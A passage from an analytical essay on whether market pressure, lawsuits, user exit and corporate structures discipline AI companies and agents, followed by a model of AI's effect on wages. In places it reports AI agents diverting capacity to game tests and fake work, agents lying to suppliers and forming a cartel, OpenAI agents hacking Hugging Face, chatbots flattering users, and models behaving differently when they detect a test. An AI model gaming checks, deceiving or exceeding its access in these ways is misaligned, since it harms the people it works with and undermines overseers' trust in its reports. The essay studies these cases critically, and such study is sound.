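The left side is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work, Π*ₐ*, reduced to allow for a possible disaster. The right side is the extra score from one more unit of diversion. The weight *ψ* is how much the score matters in the agent's objective, and *b*₀ determines how quickly the score's returns diminish. If *ψ* is small enough, useful work is worth more to the agent than even the first unit of diversion, so the agent diverts nothing and behaves well despite its bad objective.

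Now suppose that agents everywhere divert more. With less useful AI to work alongside, workers produce less, and firms want fewer of them. Pinter assumes a fixed number of workers, so wages fall until firms are willing to employ them all. Because useful AI is now scarcer and labour is cheaper, each remaining unit of useful work brings in more profit, and the agent loses more by diverting it. Pinter calls this effect price discipline, and part of it comes from the fall in workers' wages.

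Shared risk weakens this discipline. A disaster would destroy an agent's income but not reduce the value of its test scores. When other agents divert a lot, useful work becomes a worse choice than pursuing test scores, because the profits may never arrive. Widespread diversion can therefore sustain itself.

In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy can settle at either of two levels of diversion. The figures below the first row follow from his equations:

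| | Little diversion | Heavy diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of a shared disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Share of profits people can expect to keep | 86% | 2% |
| Profit from one more unit of useful work, relative to no diversion | 1.02 times | 5.2 times |
| The same, allowing for a possible disaster | 0.88 times | 0.12 times |

Price discipline is much stronger under heavy diversion, where an extra unit of useful work would be worth five times as much as normal. But people can expect to keep only 2% of the profit, so the agents keep diverting. (A third solution, with about 35% diverted, is unstable because small errors in what agents expect would grow and move the economy away from it.) The example is deliberately extreme, with a disaster that destroys 99% of output. Pinter doesn't model how an economy would end up at one level rather than the other.

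### Too much AI, or too little

Firms in the model also choose how much AI capacity to install, and in an economy with a single industry they install too much. When all of them expand, they compete for the same workers and push up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The extra diversion makes a disaster more likely. Each firm ignores these effects because its contribution is tiny. In Pinter's example, people would be best off with about 14% less capacity than firms choose.

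With two industries, firms can install too little AI. Suppose consumers want a product that combines software with a device. When device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. AI agents at software firms then gain more from real work and divert less of their capacity. In the example, software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and device agents about 0.25%. An extra unit of capacity in software raises total diversion by 0.634 units, while an extra unit in devices lowers it by 0.021. Device makers earn nothing for improving the behaviour of other companies' AI, so they stop investing too soon. This result disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other.

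A government could charge firms for AI capacity, but it would have to know which industry it was charging. In the example, a small charge on software capacity makes people better off and the same charge on device capacity makes them worse off, though charging both makes people better off overall.

Pinter also lets owners pay for checks, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for fake work. If all firms check more without changing their capacity, people don't necessarily gain, because production expands, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes some of the improvement. Moving a little money from capacity to checking helps, because it reduces diversion and risk without sacrificing useful output. This supports the claim that business buyers will pay for reliability, though they may spend too much on extra AI first.

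To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter prompted four language models, three times each, to imagine 10,000 software firms over a year and guess how much capacity AI agents would divert, how likely a shared disaster would be and how much income would remain after it. Their central guesses for diversion, before allowing for shared risk, ranged from 1% to 6.5%. With the guesses as inputs, the equations gave diversion of 1.0% to 6.6%, a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of disaster and no second, worse outcome.

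This is very weak evidence that diversion is low, because low diversion was largely an input. The language models' answers also used different meanings of diversion. Some described an agent cheating on tests inside its own firm, and others described an agent interfering with systems that firms share. Two of the 36 more detailed scenarios they supplied implied a 68% and an 83% chance of disaster. Asking AI models how often AI agents misbehave is also somewhat circular. Records of how real agents use the capacity they are given would be much more informative.

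### Whom price discipline protects

Price discipline works only because the agent's objective includes profit. An agent that gave profit no weight would divert everything it could, whatever happened to wages. The model therefore supports the market reply only for AI that broadly wants its owner's business to do well, even if it also diverts some resources.

Market discipline also protects the AI's owner rather than the public. An agent that lies to suppliers or joins a cartel, as several did in Andon Labs' vending tests, does useful work in Pinter's sense if the profits are real. Pinter's model doesn't include customers who could punish the firm by leaving, and Pinter leaves the choice between competing AI providers to future research.

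One of his extensions bears on the fear that people will lose their economic value. He reduced the share of tasks that require human labour from 65% to 55% and kept the amount of AI fixed. Output rose by about 5%, and diversion fell from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity because AI could earn more by doing useful work. Wages fell by about 11%. The AI served its owners better while workers became poorer, as the argument about obedient AI predicts, and better market discipline would not prevent this.

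### Taking the harm to court

Customers and bystanders can also make a company pay by suing it. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states separately sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitations of human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent.

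If the states are right, these suits concern conduct that the pursuit of revenue might encourage. Florida had already sued in June. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports a suit by the Canadian province of British Columbia in September and dozens by private individuals. Texas followed on October 23. The state is seeking $10,000 per violation, independent safety reviews and a ban on ChatGPT for minors, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). At that rate, 100,000 violations would cost $1 billion, so the total penalty depends heavily on what a court counts as a violation.

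No court had ruled on Texas's claims when it filed its suit. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will continue to improve them. In August, after Florida's suit and many of the private ones, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Legal pressure may have contributed, although the company could have had other reasons.

Meta's experience gives some idea of how much a company might have to pay. Before the eight states sued OpenAI, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Texas puts OpenAI's valuation at over $1.4 trillion, up from about $17 billion four years earlier. A settlement as large as Meta's would be about 1.3% of that.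 A valuation isn't cash, so paying that much could still hurt OpenAI, but investors might reasonably accept it in return for such rapid growth.

Settlements also come late. A company can spend years attracting users with a harmful feature before it pays anything, and the people who profited may have left by then. Insurance could make the company pay sooner, because premiums are due before anyone sues. But an insurer only charges for losses its client might have to cover, so premiums will hardly reflect harms whose victims can't sue or can't prove the cause.

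Politics also affects who gets sued. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. Klibanoff (2026) points out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that the Texas attorney general is running for the US Senate with the backing of Elon Musk, who competes with OpenAI. The claims may still be sound, but a penalty that depends on the interests of elected officials is less predictable than a price.

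Calling this market discipline is also a stretch. Courts enforce laws that legislatures passed, and state attorneys general use public money to bring cases that few users could afford. This part of the reply depends on people keeping their political influence, which is itself in dispute.

### Do users leave?

Users can react quickly. On February 28, 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day, according to Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use. Through March 3, they averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. Downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, techdigest.ng reports, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 51% on Saturday. Anthropic had turned down a similar partnership.

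The episode shows that switching is easy when a rival offers a similar product for little or no money. But the users were protesting a contract, not anything the chatbot had done to them. The percentages also don't measure how many people left or how many came back.

ChatGPT kept growing. By June, its market share had dropped below 50% for the first time as more consumers chose Google's Gemini, but it still had over a billion monthly users (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). It reached a billion faster than any earlier app, even as public sentiment towards AI was getting worse (TechSpot, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*). People can evidently think badly of AI and still use it more. The loss of market share might reflect distrust, but better rival products would explain it equally well.

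Investors have also reacted to AI failures. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures by language models in real use, reports that in 2023 a factual error in a promotional video for the Bard chatbot contributed to a $100 billion fall in the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet. But the investors were presumably worried about Google's ability to compete rather than about anyone the error had hurt.

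Damage to reputation accounts for almost 90% of the harms to companies in *RealHarm*. But the collection relies on publicly reported failures, so it contains many that hurt someone's reputation and leaves out harms that never reached the news.

Companies' reports to investors are a better guide to which harms they expect to pay for. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered system failures far more often than harms to society, and the results suggest that companies start disclosing a harm only where someone can hold them to account for it. The study didn't test whether the harms left out of the filings cost the companies anything. Either answer would count against the view that markets reliably notice harms, because if they cost nothing, the filings were accurate but the market was ignoring the harm,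 and if they cost something, investors were getting incomplete information about a real risk.

### Harm that never reaches the seller

Some victims of AI are not customers of the company that made it, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the states cite the incident in their suits. Hugging Face was a bystander, but it could at least identify what had attacked it. Deepfake scams are among the typical cases in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analysed 962 AI incidents. A person who loses money to one may never find out whose software made the fake, and the software company's actual customer is the scammer, who got what he wanted.

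Customers also can't punish what they don't notice. The states accuse ChatGPT of damaging users' critical thinking, a harm that victims would find hard to detect in themselves. Outsiders could find such effects by tracking many users over time, but they would need data that the company controls.

When the buyer is a firm, demand for reliability can make things worse for everyone else, because the firm checks whether an AI agent does what the firm wants. A landlord who buys rent-setting software will complain if it leaves flats empty, but not if it helps all the local landlords charge more. An insurer will reject software that pays false claims sooner than software that wears down honest claimants until they give up. These buyers are often better informed than consumers, so they do push developers to align AI with its operator. Tenants and claimants have to rely on competition between landlords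 or insurers, or on the law.

Market pressure is therefore a much better reply to the argument that AI will turn against its owners than to the argument that it will serve them too well.

### Paying AI companies when users do well

One proposal is to change what the market pays for. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a business loses track of a user's wish for meaningful connection. The recommendation system records that wish as engagement, the company counts it as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. Each measure leaves out more of what the user cared about, so everyone can hit their targets while the user ends up scrolling alone at night.

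They suggest that large groups of consumers use AI-run intermediaries to buy services for them. An intermediary would negotiate with a company, such as the maker of an AI assistant, on behalf of thousands of users. The company would be paid according to how much it had helped those users flourish, by their own standards, instead of charging a subscription or selling their attention. A gym could earn money from its members' lasting vitality rather than from their fees. The intermediary would have more bargaining power than any individual, and it could spend more on checking whether a service worked.

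This directly addresses harm that individual users can't see, and it would give companies a reason to compete on something other than attention. But it is hard to measure how well someone's life is going and how much of any change is due to an AI assistant. A person might be happier because of the assistant, a new job or the end of a bad winter. Comparing users with similar people who don't have the assistant would help estimate its average effect, but less so once nearly everyone has one.

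Any measure that determines payment becomes a target. If the intermediary asks users how they are doing, an assistant that talks to them every day could learn to influence their answers. A score for flourishing may be a better target than clicks, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still applies if the score leaves out something important.

Edelman and colleagues think the measure would be harder to distort if descriptions of people's values separated what a person considers part of living well from impulses, addictions and slogans. As an example, they cite a method in which a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. Participants then judge which of the resulting values are wiser in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

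That is encouraging evidence that people can agree on how to describe their values. Checking whether a company has served those values for a year, when its revenue depends on the answer, is a separate problem, which Edelman and colleagues list among their open questions. They also ask how to resist manipulation, who should bear the risk when benefits take years to appear, and how to pay for benefits that depend on a whole community, such as trust between neighbours, which no individual customer can buy.

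A cautious version might start with results that are fairly easy to verify, such as whether a tutoring system's pupils pass an independent exam several months later. But even a good measure would protect only the intermediary's members, and the intermediary could bargain only with the money those members had to spend.

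## Can AI companies put their missions before profit?

Customers' bargaining power would matter less if AI companies voluntarily gave up revenue whenever earning it conflicted with people's interests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe their mission as building AI that benefits humanity, and OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted unusual legal structures to protect that mission from investors. But a company that gives up revenue may fall behind rivals that don't, and it needs investors' money to keep operating.

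### Why careful companies cut corners

Suppose two companies each release a new model every year and share a market worth $20 billion. Each can test its model fully or skip some tests and release it sooner. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one skips tests, it launches first and takes $16 billion, leaving $4 billion for the other. Skipping tests also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would scare customers away from the whole industry. Each company that skips tests therefore costs itself and its rival an expected $4 billion each.

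These are the yearly profits in billions of dollars:

| | Rival tests fully | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests fully** | Company 10, rival 10 | Company 0, rival 12 |
| **Company skips tests** | Company 12, rival 0 | Company 2, rival 2 |

The company earns $2 billion more by skipping tests, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both skip them and earn $2 billion each instead of $10 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies would sign a binding agreement to test, but neither gains by testing alone.

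The companies may cooperate without an agreement if they expect to face the same choice every year. Suppose each company tests until the other skips, and then never tests again. Let *δ* be the value a company puts on a dollar of next year's profit compared with a dollar now, allowing for the chance that the contest ends first. Testing every year is worth 10/(1 − *δ*). Skipping is worth 12 this year and 2 in every later year, or 12 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Testing is at least as profitable when *δ* is 0.2 or more, a threshold most companies would easily meet.

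Cooperation is harder if cheating is difficult to detect. If a company could hide its skipped tests for two years instead of one, *δ* would have to be at least 0.45. Cooperation is harder still if one early release could settle the contest. If that release won a lasting lead worth an extra $40 billion, the threshold would rise to 0.84, even with detection after a year. Developers who think they are close to AGI may expect one release to be decisive, and may also doubt that there will be many more rounds. Extra competitors also make cooperation harder, since each has to trust all the others.

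A mission can lead a company to run tests that it would otherwise skip for profit. Suppose each company that skips tests also causes $10 billion of expected harm to the public. A company that weighted this harm more than a fifth as heavily as its own profit would test, whatever its rival did. But if the rival skipped tests, the careful company would earn nothing while the rival earned $12 billion, and investors would notice. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, discusses a prediction by economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales of "amoral drift", in which market pressure and weak legal safeguards slowly destroy companies' social missions.

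Several developers have called for binding rules and a slower pace for the whole industry, as the example would lead us to expect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. He writes that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless its rivals do too.

### What a public benefit corporation can do

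OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so the law allows their directors to sacrifice some profit. Delaware's Court of Chancery explained how such companies differ from traditional corporations in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* in July 2026. In the law professor Stavros Gadinis's summary of the ruling, directors of a traditional corporation must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while those of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests against other people's. Gadinis uses Anthropic as his main example (Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*).

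Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 shows why being a public benefit corporation could matter. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Gadinis says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors.

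They could also have taken the money. Anthropic acknowledges that the legal form does not make directors directly accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough. Someone who loses a job to the company's AI, or is hurt by it, can't sue on this ground without owning that much stock.

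Much therefore depends on who holds power inside each company. This is the position in December 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can remove directors** | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, for every seat | A trust for three seats, shareholders (with a founder majority) for three, and the trust with a board committee's consent for one | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom its two founders have long held most of the votes |
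| **Who normally decides on a release** | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management |
| **Who can stop a release** | The Foundation's safety committee | The board | Alphabet's management and board |
| **Who can sue over the mission** | State attorneys general and large shareholders | Shareholders with a minimum stake | Nobody over the mission itself |

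### OpenAI and its nonprofit parent

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later raised money through a company that capped investors' returns, and in October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation.

Besides its 26% financial stake, the Foundation holds special Class N stock, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. This stock gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the company's articles leave undefined. The Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and keep these powers.

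Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On paper, this is the clearest power to stop a release at any of the three companies. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard compiled by critics. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Kolter's independence helps, but the Foundation could replace the company's board only if directors who sit on both boards voted to remove themselves.

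OpenAI's directors have used their power over management once, on November 17, 2023, when they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had fired him left. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, Stokel-Walker reports, so the firing was not simply a fight between mission and profit.

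The survey in the Harvard Law Review attributes Altman's return to OpenAI to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to a workforce that the company couldn't replace. The employees used their economic leverage to defeat the board that was supposed to protect the mission. They might use it to defend the mission another time, but only while the company needs them.

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission in court. He had co-founded the organisation and invested $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge, and he wanted damages for the charitable arm and Altman's removal from the board. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he couldn't have control.

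On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Because the verdict was about timing, it didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission and shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

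Enforcement is now mainly up to state officials. California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, according to Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition pressed the state to intervene in the restructuring. Officials can also agree to change the terms of the 2025 agreement. One critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to reopen it to get a better price for its shares.

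### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trust's role is to help ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly. The trust elects only three of the seven directors by itself, so its majority depends on a fourth, who could break a tie. It nominates this director but can't appoint or remove them without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control, Ortutay reports.

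The trust also hasn't always used the power it had. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in October 2026, shortly before the listing. That left the trust's directors equal in number to the others, and the chief executive could break ties.

Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, however many ordinary shares the company sells. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that public shareholders can't outvote them. The special share lapses once the group holding it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to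 good corporate governance than to AI safety. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

These arrangements protect the mission from outside shareholders much better than they protect it from the founders. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the price set in November. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. The founders may well be sincere, but they still gain when the share price rises, and the trustees are the only people in the structure who don't.

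Outsiders will find it hard to enforce the trust's terms. To do so in court, a shareholder or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a full year and keep them until the case ends, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The company was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing price, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, so only a coalition of very large investors could meet this threshold. The trustees, the founders and the company can also enforce the terms, but their own conduct would probably be in dispute.

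Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. When a conventional company lists its shares, investors can vote out its directors. Anthropic's founders have avoided most of that danger, but employees and business partners still own shares, and the company may need to raise money again.

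Some scholars think the structure protects the mission too much. Governance Intelligence reports on a paper in which Fried and Reiter warn of a "deep and potentially unmanageable tension" between investors and directors who answer to a mission. They worry less about companies drifting towards profit than about self-appointed guardians wasting other people's money. Their criticism overlaps with the fear that AI companies will neglect humanity, because in both cases a few people the public didn't choose decide what benefits it.

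### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind has no comparable structure. Google bought the laboratory in 2014, and it is now part of Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation. DeepMind's mission, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", creates no duty that a court could weigh against shareholders' returns. Alphabet's directors can still pay for safety work or delay a model if they believe this protects the company's long-term value, but they would have trouble defending a delay they expected to leave shareholders permanently worse off.

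Alphabet can fund much of its AI from its established advertising business, so DeepMind depends less on persuading new investors. If the need to raise capital were the main threat to AI companies' missions, DeepMind might have the least trouble keeping to its mission, even though it has the weakest formal protection. But because Alphabet's profits depend on advertising, it also has a commercial interest in how its AI answers people.

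### When revenue won and when it waited

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor, compared the three companies' structures with their conduct in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. She concludes that all three ultimately resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". In an advance summary, *Coming Soon* (2026), she adds that share listings will weaken the incentive to put the mission first but will give activist shareholders and securities law more influence.

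A case counts against her conclusion if a company gave up something that a firm interested only in profit would have kept. By the same standard, a broken commitment counts in her favour only if the company gained commercially from breaking it.

OpenAI removed the word "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring, and over about two years it dissolved four safety teams. The last, Preparedness, closed just before OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. With these changes, OpenAI abandoned several commitments that outsiders could have held it to. They don't prove that it did less to make its models safe or that it saved money, because a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere. The scorecard also describes a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and another director held shares. This is a conflict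 between the mission and the directors' financial interests, which a rule protecting the mission from shareholders doesn't address.

Anthropic has weakened its promises in a different way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties safety measures to what its models can do. The current version allows Anthropic to go ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk rivals' models already pose. In such cases, Sharma notes, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report, which is a real safeguard. But the same reasoning leads both companies in the earlier example to skip tests, and it becomes more persuasive the more recklessly rivals act.

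Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of ads, while OpenAI sells them in ChatGPT. Anthropic's largest customers are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which pay for a predictable product, and Gadinis presents the pledge as part of that business model. Refusing ads costs Anthropic much less than it would cost a company with a billion users, many of whom pay nothing.

A better example is Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, which Anthropic released only to selected users in the spring of 2026. In a letter to investors, the founders say that holding back their most capable model until they had adequate safeguards meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". They wrote this in a document meant to sell shares, and a reputation for caution is valuable to a company with banks among its customers. Even so, a firm that cared only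 about the next few quarters would probably have sold the model.

Anthropic also kept its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, despite a clash with the US government. This is the strongest case of a company putting its mission first, because Anthropic risked losing a powerful customer and provoking its own government. Downloads of Claude jumped after Anthropic turned down the military partnership, but the company couldn't have counted on that.

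OpenAI's postponed listing is harder to interpret. It filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, but in a September interview Altman ruled out listing that year, saying it would be unwise then because of "everything happening with safety" (Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Waiting lets OpenAI deal with safety problems without public shareholders. But Altman spoke less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and days after a researcher's resignation had set off public alarm about AI, so investors might have paid less for its shares. OpenAI also kept selling new products, including a version of ChatGPT for financial firms that it launched the day before the interview. Anthropic listed in November in much the same climate, but a listing date is a poor measure of how much either company cares about safety.

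Lévesque's broadest claim is therefore too strong, since Anthropic has twice accepted a serious commercial risk. Her narrower point, that legal structure alone doesn't make companies follow their missions, is better supported. Anthropic's management made the decisions about Mythos and the military ban, and no trust or court had to force it to.

Directors can also act only on problems they know about. In its filing, Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every use, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Listing has at least forced the company to tell investors about these weaknesses. Gadinis considers monitoring the least developed part of Anthropic's approach.

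### The price of staying at the frontier

The companies' main defence is that a careful developer can do good only if it stays among the leaders, which takes enormous amounts of capital. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. That is almost 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.8 billion. Lévesque notes that the company made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. A company in this position can't ignore investors, and if it dropped out, its customers would presumably buy from someone else.

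There is some evidence that a leading company can improve its rivals' conduct. Within months of Anthropic publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy, two competing labs adopted similar frameworks. They might have paid less attention to a company that had fallen years behind.

But any developer can make this argument, including one that wrongly believes it is more careful than its rivals. Each company that stays in the race to restrain the others also gives them a reason to hurry. The defence would be more convincing if companies said in advance what evidence would make them stop, even if their rivals carried on.

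It is also a better justification for raising money than for refusing to wait. Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before approving a launch. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count. Even if a delay wiped out a whole quarter's revenue, this money would cover the loss more than seven times over. So Anthropic could afford to wait three months. Its real fear is that its rivals would use the time to pull ahead. Mowshowitz reports that the company expects to lose to them if it fails to automate AI research.

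### What the missions offer everyone else

Holding back a dangerous model does not help people whose work AI has made worthless. For them, it matters more who owns the companies and who has a say in running them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both set some wealth aside. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock, worth around $70 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would be worth about $364 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation given in Texas's lawsuit. These are huge sums for charities, but shared equally among everyone alive, they would provide a one-time payment of about $50 per person. The holdings could become much more valuable if AI took over most of the economy.

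Beneficiaries have no control over either fund. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, the Foundation's directors are mostly the company's directors, and the public votes for neither. Both companies also have wide freedom to decide how to measure the benefit they promise. People who depended on these funds would rely on the goodwill of whoever ran them.

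## Would human work lose its value?

People would have to rely on AI companies' goodwill only if they could no longer earn a living. A fall in the labour share, the fraction of economic output paid to workers, doesn't by itself mean they can't. Someone who earns $60,000 in an economy that produces $100,000 per worker gets 60% of the output. If pay rises to $80,000 and output per worker to $8 million, the share drops to 1%, but the worker earns a third more. In some economists' models, AGI drives the labour share towards zero while wages end up anywhere from above today's level to far below it.

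### Wages and the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Growth depends on bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, moving goods, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. If the amount of bottleneck work stayed the same, either growth would stop or the price of that work would rise without limit. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and possibly academic economics.

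AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work. If only people produced food while compute multiplied everything else, food would become so expensive by comparison that it would be worth using compute, and the robots it controls, to grow more. People could still farm, but alongside machines that did the same job. Supplementary work may stay entirely human, because its price never rises enough to make automation worthwhile.

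The cost of replacing workers with AI limits what they can earn. If replacing an hour of an electrician's work would take computing power that could otherwise produce $40 of goods, employers will pay up to $40 for that hour. Potters whose work hasn't been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise someone would automate pottery. Human work keeps some value as long as computing power has other uses, but pay stops rising along with the economy.

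Restrepo applies this even to jobs in which customers want a human being. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and doubts that many people would insist on a human one. He assumes in his model that enough compute can make up for any lack of human touch, but this doesn't fit every job. In *Discussion*, a published response to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of athletes, whom people watch partly because they are human and have to struggle. They don't think such jobs would prevent the growth Restrepo predicts. But the jobs could matter a lot for the labour share. If people always spent a tenth of their income on things that only a human could provide, workers could keep roughly a tenth of national income, however large it grew.

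### How small the labour share could get

Restrepo's model sets a ceiling on the labour share. Let *Q* be the total compute in the economy and *H* the compute it would take to replace everyone, with each person doing the work in which they are hardest to replace. Once AI does every kind of bottleneck work, people and compute are interchangeable. If AI also does all the supplementary work, output is

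*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *A* is what one more unit of compute produces. Workers earn *A* for each unit of compute they save, so total wages are *AH*. Dividing wages by output gives

labour share = *AH* / *A*(*Q* + *H*) = *H* / (*Q* + *H*)

*A* cancels, so the labour share doesn't depend on how productive compute is. If AI leaves some supplementary work to people, they earn less than *A* per unit, and the share is lower than the formula gives.

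Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. For ten billion people, *H* would then be between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸. This is the ceiling at three levels of total compute:

| Total compute (operations per second) | Ceiling if a brain performs 10¹⁶ | Ceiling if a brain performs 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (Restrepo's figure for today) | 99.999% | Over 99.999% |
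| 10²⁶ | 50% | 99% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.01% | 1% |

The formula applies only once AI does all growth-critical work, so the first row doesn't describe today's economy. Labour's share of US income is already only a little over half, and much of the rest goes to owners of things the formula leaves out, such as buildings and land. In the lower rows, the labour share falls quickly once computers have more capacity than all human brains combined. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would leave workers with practically none of the income.

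(A press account, Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, gives 10¹⁸ as the capacity of all human brains together. That would put the ceiling at 0.1% with today's computers, but the chapter's figure is for one brain.)

By Restrepo's figures, compute has grown about a thousandfold since 2007. At that pace, it would reach 10²⁶ in about 30 years and 10³⁰ in a little over 50. Thompson and colleagues doubt that such growth will last. The performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips, which run most AI, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits.

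### Higher wages than when?

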